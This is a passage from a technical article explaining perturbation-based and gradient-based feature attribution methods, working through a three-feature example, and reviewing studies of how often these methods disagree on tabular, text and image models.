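# Disagreement between perturbation-based and gradient-based feature attributions

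## Two ways to score input features and the access each needs

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. The parts might be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review or the entries on a loan application. People usually read the scores as a ranking or as a heatmap laid over the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats attribution as the narrow problem of splitting one prediction into contributions from its features, separate from broader work on explaining models, such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations.

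Perturbation-based methods change the input and record how the output changes, so anyone who can send inputs to a model can run them. Gradient-based methods use derivatives of the output with respect to the input, which measure how fast the output would change if an input value changed slightly. Many model owners do not let outsiders compute these derivatives. This restriction matters because the two kinds of method often produce different scores for the same model and input. Even if they always agreed, the scores could still be misleading.

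### The model, its features and the baseline

A trained model is a fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write it as a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns one real number, the score. In a classifier, the score is the amount of evidence for some class. The classifier then assigns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", by checking whether the score passes a threshold or is higher than the scores of the other classes. The numbers $x_1$ to $x_d$ are the input features. For images, a method may instead treat a patch of neighbouring pixels, called a superpixel, as one feature and keep or remove it as a unit.

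Most attribution methods compare the model's output with what it would have been without a feature. Few models accept an input with a missing feature, so the method replaces the feature with a reference value, called the baseline and written $x'$. Common baselines are zero, the average over the data, and a blurred copy of the image, and the scores can change depending on which is used.

To describe inputs with some features removed, let a mask $z$ be a list of $d$ ones and zeros, and let $f_x(z)$ be the output when the features with $z_i = 1$ keep their values and the others take their baseline values. The full mask (all ones) gives $f(x)$, and the empty mask (all zeros) gives $f(x')$.

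### Query access and gradient access

Query access, which many authors call black-box access, lets a user only submit inputs and read outputs. Gradient access also lets the user compute the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) puts gradients in a white-box tier, together with the model's weights, its activations (the values its internal units take for a given input) and the ability to train it further. It also defines a grey-box tier between black-box and white-box, in which an auditor gets some inside information, such as the probabilities from which the system samples its output. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) applies the same tiers to outside tests of frontier models and counts log-probabilities as grey-box.

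For attribution, the boundary between access tiers falls in a slightly different place. A probability is an output, so a method that uses only probabilities needs only query access. Gradient access can be much more limited than full white-box access. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which an outsider can run any computation on the system through an interface but cannot copy the parameters. A developer could provide gradients this way.

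Outsiders seldom get that much access to the leading commercial systems. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes the most powerful generative models as closed systems that users can only query, though the interface sometimes also returns the probability of an output. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. But anyone with the hardware can compute gradients on models with published weights.

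### Methods that need only queries

Occlusion is the simplest method. It sets one feature to its baseline value, queries the model again and records the drop in the output:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = x'_i]})$$

The subscript in square brackets marks the input with feature $i$ replaced. Zeiler and Fergus applied this kind of replacement to photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They moved a grey square across the image and monitored the classifier's output to learn whether it was locating the object or relying on the surroundings. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later variant that uses random pixel values instead of grey.

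LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many features at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first draw random masks. For each mask they build the altered input, for instance by greying out the missing superpixels, and query the model. They then fit a linear model to the results. In the notation above, the fit chooses an intercept $\phi_0$ and coefficients $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ to minimise

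$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\Bigl(f_x(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\bigl(-D^2/\sigma^2\bigr)$$

and the coefficients are the scores. $D$ is the distance between the altered input and the original, so inputs that resemble the original count for more, and the width $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls off. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of features with non-zero coefficients, to keep the explanation short enough to read.

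KernelSHAP uses the same kind of fit with different weights. It comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who took the weights from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Start at the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and note how far the output moves when feature $i$ has its turn. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average of that movement over all possible orders:

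$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ runs over the sets of features that could already be in place. Lundberg and Lee proved that a linear fit returns exactly these values if it has no cap on the number of features and gives each mask the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features that the mask keeps. The weight is infinite for the empty mask and the full mask, which forces the fit to pass exactly through both. As a result the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness.

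LIME's weight shrinks as a mask removes more of the input, while KernelSHAP's is high for masks that keep very few or nearly all of the features and very low for those in between. With 15 features, a mask that keeps one of them gets about 1,700 times the weight of a mask that keeps seven. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are a heuristic choice and do not in general recover the Shapley values. Their definition of absence is also more demanding than a single baseline, because they average the output over the values that the missing features might take and treat a fixed fill-in value as an approximation.

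### Methods that need derivatives

The plain gradient is the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the given input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan et al., 2013) applied it to images and called the result a class saliency map. The gradient measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the score, and it uses no baseline. Saliency maps usually show its absolute value. Ancona et al. (2017) note in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that this hides the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it.

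Gradient×Input multiplies the derivative by the feature's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. Gradient×Input therefore approximates occlusion with a zero baseline, and the estimate is exact for a linear model. A feature with value zero always scores zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues point out in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that if black is coded as 0, the map for a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

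Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, collects derivatives along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated Gradients scores a feature by multiplying the average derivative along the path from the baseline to the input by the feature's change in value. It satisfies completeness for any function that is continuous and has derivatives almost everywhere. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over steps.

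SmoothGrad responds to a different problem. Smilkov and colleagues found that the derivative of an image classifier could swing sharply between two images that no person could tell apart. They therefore average the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov et al. judged that SmoothGrad works best with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values. The method alters the input, as LIME does, but it needs gradient access because it records the derivative at each altered copy.

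| Method | Access | Baseline | Calls to the model for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | query | yes | $d + 1$ queries |
| LIME | query | yes | one query per mask; 5,000 masks in timings by Ribeiro and colleagues |
| KernelSHAP | query | yes | $2^d$ queries for the exact fit, fewer with sampled masks |
| Plain gradient | gradient | none | 1 gradient |
| Gradient×Input | gradient | zero, by implication | 1 gradient |
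| Integrated Gradients | gradient | yes | 20 to 300 gradients |
| SmoothGrad | gradient | none | about 50 gradients |

The three query methods place almost no conditions on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues let $f$ be a probability or a yes-or-no indicator, and they ran LIME on random forests as well as neural networks. The four gradient-based methods need a score that changes smoothly, at least piecewise. A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees whose output changes in steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and all four methods return only zeros. They also return zeros for a label, because a label is a thresholded score and is constant on either side of the threshold.

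### A worked example

A model with three features is enough to make these methods disagree:

$$f(x) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$$

The input is $(1,1,1)$ and the baseline is $(0,0,0)$. One can think of a detector for angry film reviews. The first two features mark the words "awful" and "dreadful", either of which is enough to fill the first term of the score. The third marks a weaker word, "slow", which adds 0.3 by itself. There are eight masks, and the model gives these outputs:

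| Features kept | none | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_1,x_2$ | $x_1,x_3$ | $x_2,x_3$ | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

At the input, $x_1 + x_2 = 2$, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change in either feature doesn't affect the first term, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. The plain gradient is therefore $(0, 0, 0.3)$. Gradient×Input multiplies each derivative by its feature's value, which is 1 here, and gives the same result. Occlusion removes one feature at a time and measures the drop in output. Removing $x_1$ leaves the output at $\min(1, 0+1) + 0.3 = 1.3$, and the same holds for $x_2$, so both score 0. Removing $x_3$ lowers the output from 1.3 to 1, so occlusion also returns $(0, 0, 0.3)$.

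SmoothGrad barely changes the scores. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, a fifth of the range from 0 to 1, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ drops below the cap in about two of every 10,000 noisy copies, so the first two features score roughly 0.0002 each.

Integrated Gradients follows the line $(\alpha, \alpha, \alpha)$ from the baseline. On that line $x_1 + x_2 = 2\alpha$, which stays under the cap until $\alpha = 0.5$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is therefore 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, averaging 0.5. The scores are $(0.5, 0.5, 0.3)$, which sum to 1.3, as completeness requires.

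The Shapley value averages what each feature adds to the output over all the orders in which the features can arrive. $x_1$ adds 1 if it arrives before $x_2$ and nothing if it arrives after. Each case covers half of the orders, so $x_1$ scores 0.5, and by symmetry so does $x_2$. The third feature always adds 0.3, so it scores 0.3. KernelSHAP's fit gives the same scores. With three features, the six middle masks all have weight 1/3, and the two infinite weights fix $\phi_0 = 0$ and a total of 1.3. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ each score $a$, then $x_3$ scores $1.3 - 2a$, and the sum of squared errors is $2(1-a)^2 + 2(1-2a)^2 + 2a^2$, which is smallest at $a = 0.5$.

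Another way to score the features is to fit a linear model to all eight masks with equal weights. Because the masks are balanced, each coefficient equals the average output with the feature present minus the average output with it absent. For $x_1$ that is $1.15 - 0.65 = 0.5$, and for $x_3$ it is $1.05 - 0.75 = 0.3$. The scores are again $(0.5, 0.5, 0.3)$.

"Slow" ranks first under the plain gradient, Gradient×Input, SmoothGrad and occlusion, while "awful" and "dreadful" tie for first under Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and the equally weighted fit. This split does not match the one between query access and gradient access. Occlusion needs only queries but gives the same top word as the plain gradient, while Integrated Gradients needs derivatives but gives the same top words as the Shapley value. An identity shown by Ancona and colleagues explains this. Occlusion with a zero baseline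 equals the feature's value times the average derivative with respect to that feature as it alone moves from zero to its actual value. For $x_1$ in the example, that path runs from $(0,1,1)$ to $(1,1,1)$, where $x_2$ already fills the cap, so the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is zero throughout. The Integrated Gradients path starts at $(0,0,0)$, and the derivative is 1 along half of it.

LIME can produce either ranking, depending on its kernel width $\sigma$. If the fit uses each of the eight masks once and $D$ is Euclidean distance, the score of $x_1$ is $q/(1+q)$, where $q = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$. This score approaches 0.5 as the kernel widens and 0 as it narrows. With a very narrow kernel, only the full input and the three inputs with one feature missing carry appreciable weight, so the fit reproduces occlusion. The ranking flips at a width of about 1.09.

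In the flat stretch beyond the cap, the output is saturated. The features have already raised it as far as they can, so neither changing one slightly nor removing it has any effect. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use the same capped sum to argue that perturbation-based and gradient-based methods both fail under saturation, though they say that Integrated Gradients fixes this particular problem. Their criticism of perturbation holds when features are removed one at a time, but removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together lowers the output by 1.0, more than three times the effect of $x_3$. Patch size matters in the same way on photographs, where Ancona and colleagues found that occlusion attributions concentrated on the main subject only with larger grey patches.

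Saturation can also arise within a single feature, and occlusion still detects the feature's effect in that case. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, but setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by 1, so occlusion scores the feature at 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same score.

The methods that agree on $(0.5, 0.5, 0.3)$ can disagree on other functions. If all three features share one cap, $f(x) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$, then at the same input the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients give each feature 1/3, while the equally weighted fit gives each 1/4 and violates completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients can also differ from each other, using $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients credits $x_1$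 with the entire output because $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two along the straight line from zero, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. The researchers call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other.

Suppose the interface returns only a label, which is "angry" whenever the score exceeds 0.5. No single removal lowers the score to 0.5 or below, so occlusion returns $(0, 0, 0)$. The equally weighted fit returns $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. Both methods give the third feature zero because its 0.3 never changes the label.

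### Input features and learned features

All of these scores belong to input features. A learned feature is a pattern that the model has come to rely on in training, such as a texture, a phrase or the shape of an ear. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish the two when they describe LIME, which explains a prediction using words or superpixels that a person can recognise, whatever the model itself computes with. They note that this approach fails for a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", because the learned feature is a tint spread over the whole picture, and no list of present and absent superpixels can express it.

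What a model has learned inside cannot be determined from the scores, even for the three-feature function. One network can compute the capped sum as $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, and another can compute it as $x_1 + x_2 - \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. On inputs of zeros and ones, the hidden unit in the first network is active only when both words are missing, and the hidden unit in the second only when both are present, so the networks have learned opposite features. But they have the same output for every input, and therefore the same derivatives, so every method in the table gives them identical scores. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and consider it desirable, because an attribution should not depend on irrelevant details of how someone built the network. Any claim about learned features based on an attribution is therefore an inference that needs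 other evidence.

That evidence usually comes from activations. Zeiler and Fergus, for instance, also recorded a feature map, the grid of activations that one learned filter produces across an image. Activity in the map fell sharply when the grey square covered the region to which the filter responded. They made the same intervention as in occlusion but measured its effect inside the network. In the scheme of Casper and colleagues, mechanistic interpretability requires weights and activations, which an interface that returned only gradients with respect to the input would not supply.

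### Faithfulness and plausibility

Feature scores can be judged on faithfulness, which is how well they match what the model uses, and on plausibility, which is how well they match what people think is important. The two are easy to confuse, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing them is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but does not reflect how the model made the prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

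Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was true to the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Usefulness cannot measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

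With images, it is easy to mistake a plausible heatmap for an accurate one, because a heatmap that falls on the object looks correct. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), an image classifier called Inception recognised a camera, but most of the pixels with high gradients lay outside it. The paper suggests that either those pixels somehow matter to the network's computation or gradients are a poor measure of importance. A viewer's sense that the highlights should fall on the camera cannot settle which explanation is right. Smilkov and colleagues also had no ground truth for SmoothGrad, so they inspected 200 images and reported that it gave more visually coherent maps than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but it leaves open whether they are closer to what the network uses.

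Jacovi and Goldberg also propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, instead of whether an explanation is faithful or not. Any explanation shorter than the model loses information, so it will always fail to match the model on some input. Anyone can check a score for the three-feature function against its formula, but a real network has no formula short enough for that, so researchers use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, warns that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

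## How much the methods disagree on the same inputs

It is easy to design a three-feature function on which attribution methods disagree. The usual starting point for whether they also disagree on trained models and real data is *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022). They interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement, turned the answers into six measures, and applied those measures to six attribution methods. They then surveyed practitioners about what they do when explanations conflict. The 2022 preprint reports eight predictive models and 24 survey participants, while the journal version (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports six models and 25 participants.

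### What data scientists count as a disagreement

The 25 data scientists in the interviews worked for technology and financial companies in the United States, and all of them used LIME, SHAP or gradient-based methods in their jobs. Twenty-two said they almost always run more than one method on the same prediction. Twenty-one (84 per cent) said they had often seen some form of disagreement between the results. The interviews show that the problem comes up in ordinary work, but the sample was small and included only regular users of these tools, so the 84 per cent can't be generalised to all data scientists.

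When asked what they meant by disagreement, 21 people named a difference in the top features, usually the top five or ten, and 19 named a difference in sign. One person had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy pushed a loan application towards denial, and another in which it pushed the application away from denial. Eighteen cared about the order of the top features, and 16 about the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary matters more than credit score.

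Almost none of the 25 respondents compared the scores themselves. Twenty-four said that scores from different methods are on different scales, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP returns Shapley values. Krishna and colleagues therefore based their measures only on ranks and signs.

### Six measures of agreement

Let $T_a$ be the set of the $k$ features with the largest scores in explanation $a$, ignoring sign, and let $r_a(i)$ be the position of feature $i$ in its ranking. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that they also put in the same position:

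$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}, \qquad \text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in T_a \cap T_b : r_a(i) = r_b(i)\}|}{k}$$

Sign agreement counts the shared features that have the same sign in both explanations. Signed rank agreement also requires them to have the same position.

The other two measures apply to any set of features a user cares about, and in the experiments on tables and text they cover all the features. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which for $d$ features without ties is

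$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \bigl(r_a(i) - r_b(i)\bigr)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, with 0 for unrelated rankings. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

The choice of measure makes a large difference. Take two invented explanations of one loan decision:

| Position | Explanation A | Explanation B |
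|---|---|---|
| 1 | income, +0.40 | debt, −0.50 |
| 2 | debt, −0.30 | income, −0.30 |
| 3 | age, +0.10 | postcode, −0.20 |
| 4 | postcode, +0.05 | age, +0.10 |

With $k = 3$, the top lists share income and debt, so feature agreement is 0.67. Only debt has the same sign in both, so sign agreement is 0.33. No feature keeps its position, so rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 0. Over all four features, the rank correlation is 0.6. Four of the six feature pairs keep their order, so pairwise rank agreement is 0.67.

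Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial when the rank correlation is below 0.50 or any of the other five measures is below 0.75. They chose these cut-offs themselves, and the agreement expected by chance differs a good deal between measures. With seven features and $k = 5$, any two top-five lists must share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Two random rankings would average 0.71 for feature agreement but only 0.14 for rank agreement. A feature agreement of 0.7 is therefore no better than chance, while a rank agreement of 0.5 is well above it.

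### Tabular data

COMPAS is a commercial system that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The COMPAS dataset gives seven features for each defendant, including age, race, sex and number of prior crimes. Krishna and colleagues trained models on it to predict whether COMPAS had rated a person as high or low risk, and trained others to predict credit risk from the 20 features in the German Credit dataset. They used logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree ensemble. The six attribution methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

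On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different groups consistently disagreed more. This split reflects how the methods are calculated, since only Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients multiply the gradient by the feature's value or its distance from the baseline.

Of the 15 possible pairs among the six methods, six contain only gradient-based methods, one is LIME with KernelSHAP, and eight combine a perturbation-based method with a gradient-based one. On COMPAS, four of the six gradient-based pairs disagreed, although they should have agreed if access to the network's internals were what divided the methods. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reproduced the COMPAS result using only methods that use the network's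 internals, and also found low agreement on which features mattered most for a given defendant.

Koenen and Wright also compared the same methods one feature at a time across all the defendants, checking whether two methods gave the feature high scores for the same people. Most methods other than plain gradients correlated highly here. Two methods can therefore rank one person's features differently but still agree on which defendants' age mattered a lot, for example.

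Averages hide some of the disagreement. For the neural network on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants, meaning that features one method ranked higher tended to be ranked lower by the other. Krishna and colleagues found similar patterns on German Credit, where disagreement was at least as strong. Disagreement was also at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, and they suggest that more complex models are harder for any method to summarise.

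More features did not by themselves increase disagreement much. Overall agreement in the neural networks changed little when the study added two tabular datasets, the larger with 128 features. But on the 128-feature data, LIME and KernelSHAP correlated substantially less with the other methods than on smaller tables. This is one of the few results in the study that show a gap between perturbation-based and gradient-based methods.

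### Text

For text, Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word, to sort AG_News sentences into four news categories. Its accuracy was about 91 per cent. They explained its predictions on 7,600 test sentences and set $k$ to 11, about a quarter of the words in an average sentence.

Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but the methods often picked the same words in a different order. The plain gradient and Gradient×Input, for example, had a feature agreement of 0.61, against roughly 0.25 for random picks from a sentence of 44 words. Exact positions are hard to match in so long a list, and the chance level is only about 0.02. Krishna and colleagues describe the low rank scores as disagreement on over 90 per cent of the top features, which makes it sound as if the methods picked different words.

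The gradient-based methods agreed better with one another than with the query methods, and the gap widened as $k$ grew. LIME's rank correlation with the other five methods averaged 0.273, and KernelSHAP's averaged 0.113. Too few queries are unlikely to explain these low figures, because Krishna and colleagues raised the number of altered sentences until the scores stopped changing noticeably, at about 500.

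A later study of text contradicts this apparent division by access to the model. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) used e-SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their model was DistilBERT, a compact transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They compared plain and input-multiplied versions of the gradient and Integrated Gradients with two query methods, LIME and Partition SHAP, a relative of KernelSHAP that removes words in nested groups.

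Kamp and colleagues score each word by the share of methods that put it in their top $k$, then average over the words that at least one method chose. Because $m$ methods make $mk$ choices in total, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{k}{|T_1 \cup \dots \cup T_m|}$$

For two methods this is $1/(2-F)$, where $F$ is their feature agreement on that sentence. It ranges from 0.5, when they share no words, to 1, when they share all of them. A value of 0.6 means that the methods share only a third of their chosen words.

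LIME and Partition SHAP agreed most, by a clear margin when $k$ was small. Every pair that included Integrated Gradients or Gradient×Input was in the group with the lowest agreement. The plain gradient agreed with LIME and Partition SHAP less than they agreed with each other, but more than it agreed with Integrated Gradients or Gradient×Input. Kamp and colleagues say that this contrasts with the earlier finding of higher agreement among gradient-based methods.

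The two studies differ in too many ways for either to refute the other. Krishna and colleagues picked the top words by the absolute value of the score, while Kamp and colleagues took the highest scores, so a word that counted strongly against the predicted label would make the first list but not the second. Kamp and colleagues also did not include KernelSHAP, which had the weakest correlations on AG_News. The two studies used different tasks and networks.

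An earlier experiment suggests that the amount of disagreement depends on the network. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) ran the same methods on both types of network, a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads in both directions) and DistilBERT, over five datasets. Two of the datasets are for identifying the sentiment of film reviews, and three are for identifying the relation between two sentences. The experiment compared LIME, the only query method, with Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two variants of SHAP derived from these. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues) passes differences from a reference input back through the network, so it needs access to the network's internals.

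Their measure was Kendall's τ over all the words, which without ties equals twice the pairwise rank agreement minus one, so that 0 is chance. Averaged over the five datasets, their figures come to:

| Pair | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.53 | 0.11 |

On the BiLSTM, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, the two methods with access to the network's internals, agree best, as Krishna and colleagues found for their LSTM. On DistilBERT that advantage disappears, as in the study by Kamp and colleagues. Integrated Gradients is slightly closer to LIME than to DeepLIFT there, though this holds on only three of the five datasets. The drop in agreement between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT from the BiLSTM to DistilBERT is much larger. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from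 film reviews, their τ was 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT. At a τ of 0.05, they ordered about 52 per cent of word pairs the same way, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

A follow-up paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), reports similar results with two other correlation measures, so the choice of Kendall's τ does not explain the low agreement. Agreement was not much higher between methods that estimate the same quantity. The two SHAP variants both approximate the Shapley value, but their τ averaged only 0.28 across the two networks.

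Attribution methods also disagree on DNA sequences. *Position* (2026), a position paper on genomic models, compares five methods on three DNA models and five DNA-binding proteins. The methods include LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and in-silico mutagenesis, which swaps single letters of the sequence and records the change in output, much as occlusion does with words. Agreement between methods was low in both rank correlation and overlap of the top 20 positions, and no single model or protein accounted for this.

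### Comparison with human annotations

Kamp and colleagues also compared each method's top words with those that three annotators had highlighted as important in the e-SNLI dataset. LIME and Partition SHAP matched the annotators best at a fixed $k$, followed by the plain gradient. This is evidence of how plausible the explanations are to people, but DistilBERT may not have relied on the words the annotators marked.

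Part of the advantage of the query methods and the plain gradient came from the fixed $k$. Kamp and colleagues proposed a dynamic $k$, the number of words in a sentence that score higher than both their neighbours and above the sentence average. It averaged 4.5 words for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, while people had highlighted about four. With the dynamic $k$, the advantage disappeared, mainly because Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input improved.

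The dynamic $k$ increased agreement between methods only modestly. Compared with a fixed $k$ of four, it added 0.02 to the summed agreement scores for Gradient×Input and 0.01 for Integrated Gradients, and above five words it added nothing. Kamp and colleagues tested one model on one task and caution against generalising.

The methods rank differently on film reviews. LIME-LLM, a variant of LIME, has a language model rewrite the sentence fluently instead of deleting words from it. *LIME-LLM* (2026) reports how well several methods separate the words people highlighted in SST-2 from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Integrated Gradients scored 0.665 and LIME-LLM 0.681. LIME-LLM beat ordinary LIME by 34 per cent, which puts ordinary LIME at about 0.51, barely above chance. Agreement with people therefore doesn't rank the two families consistently either, and it can depend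 on how a query method alters the text.

### Images

In the study by Krishna and colleagues, agreement between methods varied most on photographs. They used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 1,449 pictures from the PASCAL VOC 2012 dataset. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored superpixels taken from the dataset's segmentation maps, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Other pairs of gradient-based methods also disagreed strongly.

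The two families ranked different things, so the results are not evidence that query access gives consistent explanations of images and gradient access gives noise. Segmentation maps outline whole objects, so LIME and KernelSHAP, which use the same kind of fit, probably had only a few regions to rank, while the gradient-based methods had to rank tens of thousands of pixels. Two heatmaps could both highlight the dog in a picture and still have a correlation near zero, because most of the ranked pixels are in the background and have tiny scores. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on how finely the image is divided.

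The image experiments did not compare any perturbation-based method with a gradient-based one, so they don't show whether the two types of method explain the same photograph differently. Adding up the pixel scores within each superpixel could make this comparison possible, because all six methods could then rank the same regions.

### Agreement and correctness

Some researchers have used agreement between methods as a test of quality. Neely and colleagues trace this practice to a 2019 argument by Jain and Wallace about attention weights, which determine how much each word in a language model draws on the others. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention were a faithful explanation, it should correlate with established attribution methods, but they found only a weak correlation.

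Neely and colleagues object that the established methods do not correlate with one another. If agreement were the test, at most one of their methods could be close to the ideal on DistilBERT, and the correlations would not show which one. They also doubt that there is one correct ranking. A list of word scores covers only a small part of what a model does, so several different lists might be equally faithful. For example, if two words together make two sentences contradict each other, it isn't clear which word should rank higher.

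That argument makes disagreement weaker evidence of error, but it does not show that any particular list is faithful. Two methods can also agree and both be wrong, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out in a study of flood detection from radar images. In that study, the scores of a single method also shift with its settings. The rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP therefore does not show that either is right, since two methods that grey out the same regions can make the same mistake.

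### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

In their closing survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, 13 academics and 12 who worked in industry, five pairs of explanations each for the neural network trained on COMPAS. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. The researchers had picked the pairs for strong disagreement, and in 68 per cent of responses, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

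When participants were then asked which explanation they would rely on, they answered "it depends" in 38 per cent of cases. Some wanted to see the feature values or ask a subject expert. Participants chose KernelSHAP most often, in 66.7 per cent of the conflicts in which it appeared, compared with 7.0 per cent for Gradient×Input. Those from industry favoured KernelSHAP more strongly than academics did.

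Their reasons had little to do with how well the explanation fit the model. In a third of the answers, people cited a method's theory or publication date, and treated newer methods as better. In another 32 per cent, they said one explanation matched intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. In a further 23 per cent, they said LIME and SHAP are the right tools for tabular data, often without further argument. People who favoured LIME and SHAP in their own work also said these methods are easy to understand, have standard implementations and work on black-box models.

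Race is one of the seven COMPAS features, and one participant took the weight that Gradient×Input gave to age and race as a possible sign of bias in the data. If another method ranks race near the bottom for the same defendant, whether the model looks biased may depend on which method the data scientist habitually uses.

Of the 19 survey respondents who had used explanation methods and answered questions about their everyday work, 14 said they ran into disagreements. Seven of the 14 resolved them by personal preference or rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or one with well-documented software. Five did not know how to resolve them or did not try. The study's headline figure of 86 per cent refers to these 12 of the 14. The other two said they would use a quantitative measure of faithfulness.

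## The view that the methods answer different questions

Two attribution methods can rank the same features in opposite orders without either being wrong. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

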